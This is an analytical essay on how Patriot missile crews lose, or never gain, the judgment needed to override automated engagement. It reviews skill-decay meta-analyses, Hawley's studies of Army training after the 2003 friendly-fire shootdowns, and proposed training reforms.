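Earlier reviews of the research suggested that people lose a skill quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose an operator scores 80 on a test of manual engagement on the last day of his course. If his skill follows that curve, he might score 68 after a month, 62 after three months and 58 after a year, so a refresher at six months would come after most of the loss. If he instead lost a steady two points a month, he would still score 68 at six months. (These scores are invented.)

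Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from about 8,700 people. In most of the studies, researchers trained a group, tested it immediately, and tested it again after a period without practice. Arthur and colleagues expressed the change as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of scores (the standard deviation). A negative *d* means people got worse.

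| Time without practice | Results | Mean *d* | Rank of the average person among 100 just-trained people, from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 | 51st |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.03 | 15th |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.54 | 6th |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.95 | 17th |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 | 26th |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.42 | 8th |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.04 | 15th |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.28 | 10th |

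The last column converts *d* to a rank, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both tests. After more than a year without practice, the average soldier would do about as well as the soldier who ranked tenth from the bottom out of 100 on the last day of training.

This doesn't mean he has lost 90 percent of his skill. If the soldiers averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 5, a *d* of −1.28 would bring him down to about 74. With a standard deviation of 15, he would fall to about 61. Arthur and colleagues themselves blur this point when they write that after a year the average participant performed at less than 92 percent of the earlier level. They probably meant that about 92 percent of just-trained people would do better, which matches the *d* of −1.4 in their abstract. (Their table gives −1.28.)

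Skill doesn't decline steadily across the intervals in the table. People seem to do better after two months than after two weeks, but skills don't recover through disuse. The studies at each interval used different tasks, and some tasks are much easier to forget than others. Arthur and colleagues had planned to fit a curve, but the data were too lopsided for the statistics they needed. Half of the results cover a gap of one to seven days and only three cover more than a year, so the table is least reliable for the long gaps that matter most to a missile crew. Laboratory studies produced 88 percent of the results.

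*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis of 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, is more useful for long gaps because it treats time as a continuous variable. It estimates that skill loss grows by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. Half of the gains from training disappear after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for measures that mix the two.

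These figures refer to losing half of the improvement from training, rather than half of total ability. If training raised an operator's accuracy from 40 to 80 percent, accuracy would fall to about 60 percent after six and a half months. If training cut the time he needed from 60 seconds to 30, he would need about 45 seconds after 13 months.

The estimates apply only to skills that involve movement. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that appears to report the same research, excludes tasks such as reciting the steps of a procedure because they require only speech. The estimates therefore apply better to operating a console than to judging whether a silent, descending aircraft is probably friendly.

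The 2025 article also warns that people relearn a skill during testing. Someone who is clumsy on the first attempt may be nearly back to normal by the fifth, and an average over all five would hide most of the loss. A crew that has to take over from the automation in combat may get only one attempt.

### What makes a skill last

Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task and types of test, averaging over all the intervals:

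| Less loss | Mean *d* | More loss | Mean *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | −0.76 | Cognitive tasks | −1.18 |
| Scored on speed | −0.33 | Scored on accuracy | −1.02 |
| Recognizing the answer | −0.86 | Recalling the answer | −0.98 |
| Tested in the same conditions as training | −0.95 | Tested in different conditions | −2.14 |
| Fixed sequence of steps | −0.73 | Continuous task or problem solving | −1.06 |

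Taking over an engagement has most of the features in the table's right-hand columns. The work is more mental than physical, and accuracy matters more than speed. The operator also has to recall possible explanations rather than recognize them, since the display won't list "friendly jet with a broken transponder" as an option. The table suggests that an out-of-practice operator could still work the console quickly while making worse decisions.

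Some of these comparisons are shaky. Only four results came from tests in different conditions. People can also stay fast by accepting more errors, so a small loss of speed doesn't prove that they have kept the skill. The meta-analysis excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task mentally during the gap, so an operator who thinks through difficult engagements off duty might keep his judgment better than the cognitive figure suggests.

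The evidence on fixed sequences conflicts. Arthur and colleagues found that people forgot them more slowly than continuous tasks, the opposite of what they had expected. They suspected that the mix of tasks was responsible, because 85 of the 120 results for continuous tasks involved cognitive work, compared with 24 of the 58 for fixed sequences. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, did find more decay for fixed sequences. Both found that people lose more when they go longer without practice and when the task makes heavy cognitive demands. So we can't assume that a crew will remember a drill just because its steps always come in the same order.

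Overlearning, or continuing to practice after reaching the required standard, should also help. If a trainee needs ten attempts to get through a procedure without an error, five more attempts are 50 percent overlearning. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on retention, and a 1992 meta-analysis found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but only 30 of their results came with any information on overlearning, and the amount didn't vary much among those.

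People keep learning after their first error-free attempt, so one clean run is a poor sign of mastery. A crew that qualifies on its first clean run has little margin for forgetting if it goes months without practicing.

### Predicting when soldiers will forget a task

The U.S. Army Research Institute developed a method for predicting when soldiers will forget a particular task, which a commander can't learn from an average across many tasks. Someone who knows the task answers questions about it, such as how many steps and facts a soldier must remember, how much thinking it requires, whether it has a time limit, and whether a checklist or the equipment itself helps the soldier. The answers earn points, and the total predicts the share of soldiers who could still do the task after a certain number of months without practice.

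In a simplified procedure for stopping an automatic engagement when the target may be a friendly aircraft, the operator selects the track, queries its identity, compares its path with the reserved corridors, asks the battalion station for information, decides whether to hold fire, and enters the command. He has to remember where the corridors are and what the rules of engagement allow. He may have 20 seconds, which leaves no time for a checklist. If he forgets to compare the path with the corridors, nothing on the display alerts him. Almost every answer points to poor retention, so the method would predict that soldiers forget this procedure early.

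The skill of bringing a launcher to "ready" should fade much more slowly than the skill of stopping a mistaken launch, because readying a launcher takes few steps and little thought. A unit that practiced both equally often would probably remain good at the first while getting worse at the second.

The prediction depends on how the rater describes the task. "Decide whether to hold fire" is one step on paper, but it contains most of the difficulty. A rater who treats it like any other step will overestimate how long soldiers remember the procedure. These errors can spread into training plans. DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defense study, found that the way planners represent learning and forgetting greatly influences the results of their training models.

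### Pilots and endoscopists

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they also supervise automation that does work they were trained to do by hand. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested pilots in a simulator and found that their hand flying remained fairly good. The thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, had declined more.

This matches the difference between physical and cognitive tasks in the meta-analysis, and it is bad news for missile crews. A pilot who can still hold a heading when the autopilot disconnects has kept a valuable skill. A Patriot operator has no equivalent of hand flying because the computer guides the missile in both modes, so his contribution is mostly cognitive.

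A 2025 Polish study looked at a skill closer to spotting a mislabeled track. In colonoscopies done without AI assistance, endoscopists found precancerous growths less often after AI became routine at their clinics than before. These doctors had kept doing colonoscopies, so the result suggests that one skill in a job can weaken even while a person regularly does the rest of the job. Patriot crews are in a similar position, since they sit at the same displays whether or not they judge the tracks themselves.

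But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also can't easily separate lost skill from a change in habit. A doctor used to a computer pointing out growths may search less carefully when it is off, although he could still find them if he tried. The remedy depends on the cause, because a warning might change a habit, but a lost skill needs practice.

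### Short tours and rote drills

Tatel cites a 1999 study of a task closer to a Patriot crew's. People who had learned to operate a gunner's position or a missile launcher in a tank lost that knowledge without practice, and simple refresher exercises often didn't restore it.

Hawley's investigation is good evidence about how the Army prepared its Patriot crews, but it can't show how fast their skills fade, because that requires testing the same people twice.

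Hawley writes that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army lowered the experience level of its operating crews and cut individual and crew training while relying more on automatic mode. Hawley (2007) adds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the air-defense branch's assignment practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both the battery and the battalion station. Ten years later, he still thought that operators left hands-on positions before they became truly proficient, largely because of routine personnel practices.

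Turnover can weaken a unit even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose operators need 18 months to become proficient and the Army moves them to other jobs after 24. If their arrivals are spread evenly, only a quarter of the operators will be proficient at any time. Keeping each of them for another year would raise that to half. (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic explains why Hawley worries about personnel policy as much as about the courses.)

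The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over high-level judgment, and objected to "crews trained to such a limited standard" operating such a lethal system. According to Hawley, the Army taught crews to fight the air battle in much the same way as it taught them to pack up and move the battery. It then evaluated individuals and units only on routine drills. Crews and commanders performed these drills well and so believed they were ready for combat.

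Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain how a trainee could pass every test and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. The standards covered one task at a time, in sequence. An operator could correctly query a track, report it and ready a launcher without ever having to decide which of those actions the situation called for.

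These tests would also hide skill decay. A crew that rehearses a drill every month will keep scoring high when the Army tests it on that drill. But the crew may not have judged a doubtful track since its initial training, and the tests don't measure how well it would do that.

### Lost, or never learned?

Two operators might both score 50 on a test of manual engagement today. If one scored 85 when he qualified and the other scored 52, only the first has lost much skill, and he will probably relearn it fairly quickly. The second never had it, so a refresher won't help him much. An investigator who tested them only after an accident couldn't tell which of them had lost skill.

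Sometimes the loss is clear. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification. They had presumably met the standard once, so most had lost the skill.

There is good reason to suspect that many Patriot operators had never learned to engage manually. After talking to people who knew the system, Hawley and colleagues estimated that an officer could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months, including as little as four months on the job. An enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant in about nine months. The soldier's initial course lasted 19 weeks, and more than half of it covered maintenance.

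Hawley and colleagues compared this training with that for two similar jobs. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify for the equivalent position, and American controllers of long-distance air traffic needed 28 to 40 months. They also cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. At 40 hours a week, the officer's eight months allow at most about 1,400 hours of practice. The enlisted soldier spends less than half of a 19-week course on the air battle, or under 380 hours.

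Time in training is only a rough guide to skill, and Hawley and colleagues don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers have found the right length of training. The 5,000-hour figure is for reaching expertise, and the Army may need only competence. But the gap is large, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had still not lengthened training substantially.

Automation can prevent people from learning. With a manual system, a trainee can start with easy situations and work up to hard ones. Hawley and colleagues cite Bainbridge's point that an automated system often doesn't allow this, because it handles the easy cases and leaves the person only the hard ones. They also cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who warns that when a computer filters the information, new users may never see the patterns that experts learned to recognize. As users get used to receiving answers, he says,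 they "lose or never develop" the ability to search for themselves. The right remedy depends on whether a crew has lost the skill or never developed it.

If this is right, researchers who look only for decay will underestimate the problem, because they measure loss from the level a person reached in training, and someone who learned little can lose only a little. An operator who improves from 40 to 45 and then falls back to 40 has lost five points. One who improves from 40 to 85 and then falls to 65 has lost twenty, but is still far better at the job.

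Bainbridge also worried that automated systems depended on the skills of people who had previously run the process by hand. Those operators could step in when the automation failed because of that experience, which the next generation would not have. In a small cursor experiment by Kessel and Wickens, manual practice made people better monitors, which is consistent with this concern.

Something similar may have happened with Patriot. A soldier who learned to fight with the older Hawk missile at 20, the year before the Army fielded Patriot, would have been 40 by the invasion of Iraq. The Army had probably promoted or retired most of his generation by then, and many console operators would have known only Patriot. A new automated weapon may therefore perform best in its early years, when its supervisors still remember how to do the work themselves. A trial with those supervisors would make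 the weapon look safer than it will be with their successors.

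## What training keeps a crew able to take over?

A crew needs to practice recognizing when the system is wrong more than it needs to practice working the controls. An operator who takes over from Patriot mostly takes over decisions, such as whether to believe a classification and whether to hold fire. Few operators now have learned to make these decisions on older, less automated weapons.

Barnett and Holmquist, in *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, cite a 1991 finding that pilots returned to manual control with little difficulty in routine flight but made many errors in abnormal conditions. The pilots knew how to fly by hand, so they probably made these errors because they had trouble working out what was happening.

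Drills are still useful, because an operator with 20 seconds left shouldn't have to think about how to enter a hold-fire command. But this drill helps him only after he has decided to hold fire.

### Novice crews and adaptive crews

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, wrote training guidance for commanders after watching a Patriot unit prepare for a software test. The unit had completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews weren't meeting their performance objectives.

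Hawley and Mares proposed training in two stages. Crews first develop "routine expertise" by practicing ordinary engagements, in which everything is what it appears to be. They then develop "adaptive expertise" by facing confusing situations and surprises, while an expert gives them immediate feedback.

The proposal draws on Gary Klein's account of how experts decide under time pressure. An expert recognizes a familiar pattern, as in Endsley's theory, then recalls what to do about it and imagines how that would turn out. An operator who has practiced only with missiles has no pattern for a damaged friendly jet, and more practice with missiles will make him reach the wrong answer faster.

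This kind of training needs many scenarios, because trainees start to recognize and "game" a scenario after about three uses. A crew that runs five scenarios a month would need 20 different ones a year. Instructors also have to explain why a decision was right or wrong, since a crew can make the right decision by luck.

Hawley and Mares used one battalion's certification program as an example:

| Stage | Deadline after a soldier arrives | Air battle to handle |
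|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90 days | Low intensity |
| Intermediate | 180 days | Medium intensity |
| Advanced | 270 days | High intensity |

They liked the gradual structure but thought 270 days was too short to develop real expertise. People they interviewed called the Army's entry-level crew certification, which comes at the end of the intermediate stage, a "learners permit". A more intense battle isn't necessarily more ambiguous, so a crew could learn to handle forty real missiles without ever having to doubt a track.

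### Seven proposals from 2019

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes based on their interviews with Patriot soldiers and their review of earlier research:

| Proposed change | Weakness it targets |
|---|---|
| Standard measures of supervisory skills | Evaluations that mostly record outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile |
| Teaching why the system does something | Operators who know the procedures but not how the system works |
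| Building a mental model of the whole command structure early in training | Poor understanding of one's own role in the battle |
| Discussing the "third and fourth order effects" of actions, in team scenarios away from the console | Too little practice at thinking beyond an action's immediate result |
| Crew resource management, which teaches a crew to use all its people, information and equipment | Crews that work out how to cooperate by trial and error |
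| Teaching which data and messages contribute to situation awareness, and where they come from | Difficulty combining critical information |
| Cross-training in other crew members' roles before deployment | Operators who have to do two jobs at once |

The second proposal addresses the problem soldiers ranked as most harmful, but the first may do more to change what units practice. If evaluators record only the outcome, a crew that fires at a real missile without checking scores as well as one that checked. Evaluators could also record whether the operator queried the track or asked another station about it. But they would have to vary the situations, or crews would learn to do the checks by rote.

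None of the seven proposed changes to training is aimed mainly at vigilance, which Drzymala and colleagues consider hard to train outside deployment. The changes are also untested. The interviews help identify what is wrong with training, but they don't show whether these changes would fix it.

### What trials of training have found

A small trial with Patriot soldiers tested practice with hard cases. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program with five modules set in a fictional war. The first module has three decision points and the second has four. The last three modules have more decision points and give the trainee less help. If a trainee's choices in these later modules differ greatly from the experts', the program shows catastrophic consequences and lets the trainee reconsider.

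Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried the training program and reported significant improvement in six of 11 areas. The gains in the other five were smaller and not significant. The soldiers rated their own improvement, which is a serious weakness because people often judge their own awareness poorly. The program also puts the relevant data on one page, so soldiers don't practice finding information scattered across a real console. A stronger test would give soldiers with and without the training the same unfamiliar tracks some months later and count their mistakes.

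The scoring compares each trainee's choices with those of a panel of experts. Suppose the experts would query a track first, call the battalion second and hold fire third, and would reject two other options, readying more launchers and firing. The program gives each rejected option a rank of 4, squares the differences between the trainee's ranks and the experts', and adds them up. A trainee who swaps the experts' second and third choices scores 2, which is 8 percent of the worst possible score of 26 and counts as "similar" to the experts.

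Another trainee fires first, then queries the track and calls the battalion. He scores 12, or 46 percent, which still counts as "related" to the experts' answer, even though he may have shot down a friendly aircraft. The options in this example are invented, but the program does use this scoring rule. A better rule would heavily penalize the mistakes that matter most.

Hawley's team also tried expert-led practice with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley reports that the training worked well and that the soldiers responded well to it, but he gives no figures. He was evaluating an approach his own team had recommended.

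Crew coordination training has some support from Army aviation. Hawley and Mares cite a 1995 study by Grubb and colleagues in which the training significantly improved aircrews' performance. The results were equivalent to those of keeping the same crews together, which would be useful for Patriot units with high turnover. But Hawley and Mares give no sample size, and "equivalent" may mean only that the study found no significant difference.

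A Patriot crew also has to coordinate with people it can't see. The 2003 order to bring launchers to "ready" went from one station to another, so practicing inside a single van would not have exposed the misunderstanding. The Army has a facility where crews can train with the whole chain of command connected. According to Hawley, crews often arrived needing extensive remedial training from the facility's staff before they could use it.

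Exposing trainees to automation failures should make them check the automation more, but it can also make them distrust it too much. In their review, Barnett and Holmquist describe a simulator experiment in which pilots responded to an automated engine-fire warning without verifying it, although their other instruments didn't confirm the fire. Practice with false warnings might have taught them to look at those instruments first. But Barnett and Holmquist also report that operators typically trust automation until it fails and then distrust it almost completely. A missile crew that lost trust in this way might hold fire on a real missile.

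How often the system fails in training therefore matters. If it mislabels one track in 100, a trainee would have to assess about 1,000 tracks to see ten mistakes, which would take over four hours at 15 seconds each. If the instructor made half of the labels wrong, the trainee would see ten mistakes in five minutes but might learn to expect one on every other track. A sensible course could use frequent failures to teach diagnosis, then move to a realistic rate to teach when checking is worthwhile. There is some support for this in the complacency experiments where people monitored better when reliability varied, but those experiments didn't test whether the benefit lasts or carries over to a different kind of failure.

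Hawley and Mares recommend periodic refresher training throughout a soldier's assignment. They also advise repeating the basics, especially if more than a month passes between initial training and crew training. They don't compare different schedules, but the rate of forgetting allows a rough estimate of how much the interval matters. If an operator loses half of his remaining gain from training every six and a half months, and each refresher fully restores it, he will have about 73 percent of the gain left just before a quarterly session and about 28 percent just before a yearly one. However, repeating the same drill every quarter would maintain only the ability to perform that drill.

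### Can anyone train for a failure nobody foresaw?

Hawley doubts that simulators can solve the problem, because the extreme situations in which people need to intervene are the hardest to rehearse. Trainers can recreate the 2003 shootdowns, but the next failure may look different. He calls such accidents "normal", Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system inevitably produces as its parts interact in unexpected ways.

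There is good reason not to rely on a list of known failures, but a crew can sometimes catch a failure it has never rehearsed. Operators who routinely check whether another radar shows the same track could catch both a mislabeled jet and a false missile caused by interference. This habit is less useful when time is short and communications are poor, as they were for the crew that shot down the Tornado. Trainees may also assume that the few surprises they have seen represent everything they will meet in combat, a warning Hawley and Mares take from Sidney Dekker.

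Hawley's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks people can't realistically be expected to stay highly vigilant through long periods when nothing unusual happens, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Practice with doubtful tracks won't help an operator who isn't looking at the screen. Shorter watches and regular breaks would probably help that operator more than another course.

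Even so, Hawley doesn't oppose such weapons. He wants users to accept that the system can be wrong, to let trust grow with experience, and to train on "tough cases". He also objects to the military's one-way process for developing systems, from written requirements to field use.

### How the Army and Navy prepared their crews

An organization can make up for some of an individual's limits by having others check his work and by teaching everyone to expect errors. In the CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organizations shape how far people rely on similar machines.

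The Army relied on automatic engagement and rote drills, but Navy sailors could identify tracks by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment could malfunction and told sailors their training would never end.

The manual also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF reply. A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado. Telling people that equipment can fail does little good if the procedure then treats a missing reply as proof of hostility.

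The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of organization from those of system design. According to a table in the CSET report, an Aegis crew can automate IFF queries, identification and the removal of false tracks separately, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. Navy crews may therefore have kept more control partly because their system gave them more settings.

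The Vincennes shootdown, which Kahn and colleagues use to show that the Navy's approach can fail too, is weak evidence about the Navy's reformed training. It happened in 1988, three years before the manual they quote. After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years on research that, according to Hawley and Mares, led it to emphasize expertise, adaptive decisions and team training.

The Gettysburg, a more relevant case, fired on its own side's jets a month after the CSET report appeared. Investigators blamed poor training and teamwork, so the Navy may not have followed its own lessons. Neither service's record shows how many friendly aircraft its crews correctly left alone, so we can't tell which approach is safer.

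*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys software. It argues that better organizational culture in the Army couldn't have prevented Patriot's 2003 malfunction, which came from a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development. This is persuasive about the Tornado, because tighter criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile might have spared it even with the same crew. But crews will still need to catch the classification errors that developers miss.

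### What changed after 2003

The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like the 2003 shootdowns in training. It also came to accept that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. Units gained access to separate training equipment to supplement Patriot's built-in training software.

The Army was slower to change how it taught. In his 2011 article, Hawley wrote that the Army had done little to follow up on his team's proposal to rebuild training around expert-led practice. He also quoted the Pentagon's testing director, J. Michael Gilmore, as saying that Patriot required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley said most of the changes to training were still additions to older courses.

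Researchers have since given copies of the desktop trainer to the Air Defense School and several Patriot organizations. But in 2019 Drzymala and colleagues found that the Army still taught and evaluated system operation mainly as a set of procedures. The soldiers they interviewed knew the dangers of automation bias, so the Army seems to have changed crews' attitudes more than it improved their understanding of the system.

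The Army's next command system makes that understanding more important. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes a common system that first connects Patriot with THAAD, a defense against longer-range ballistic missiles, and later adds other weapons. Drzymala and colleagues watched three days of operational testing of the Army's integrated system and intended their proposals partly for its crews. Hawley and Mares warned in 2007 that connecting systems this way would probably make the operators' job more demanding.

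A network could make it easier to compare radars, but operators would need to know which radar each track came from. If two stations display the same radar's error, their agreement doesn't show that the track is correct. Instructors could train crews to check by showing them a false missile track that appears at both stations but comes from only one radar, and seeing whether anyone asks about its source before the launch.
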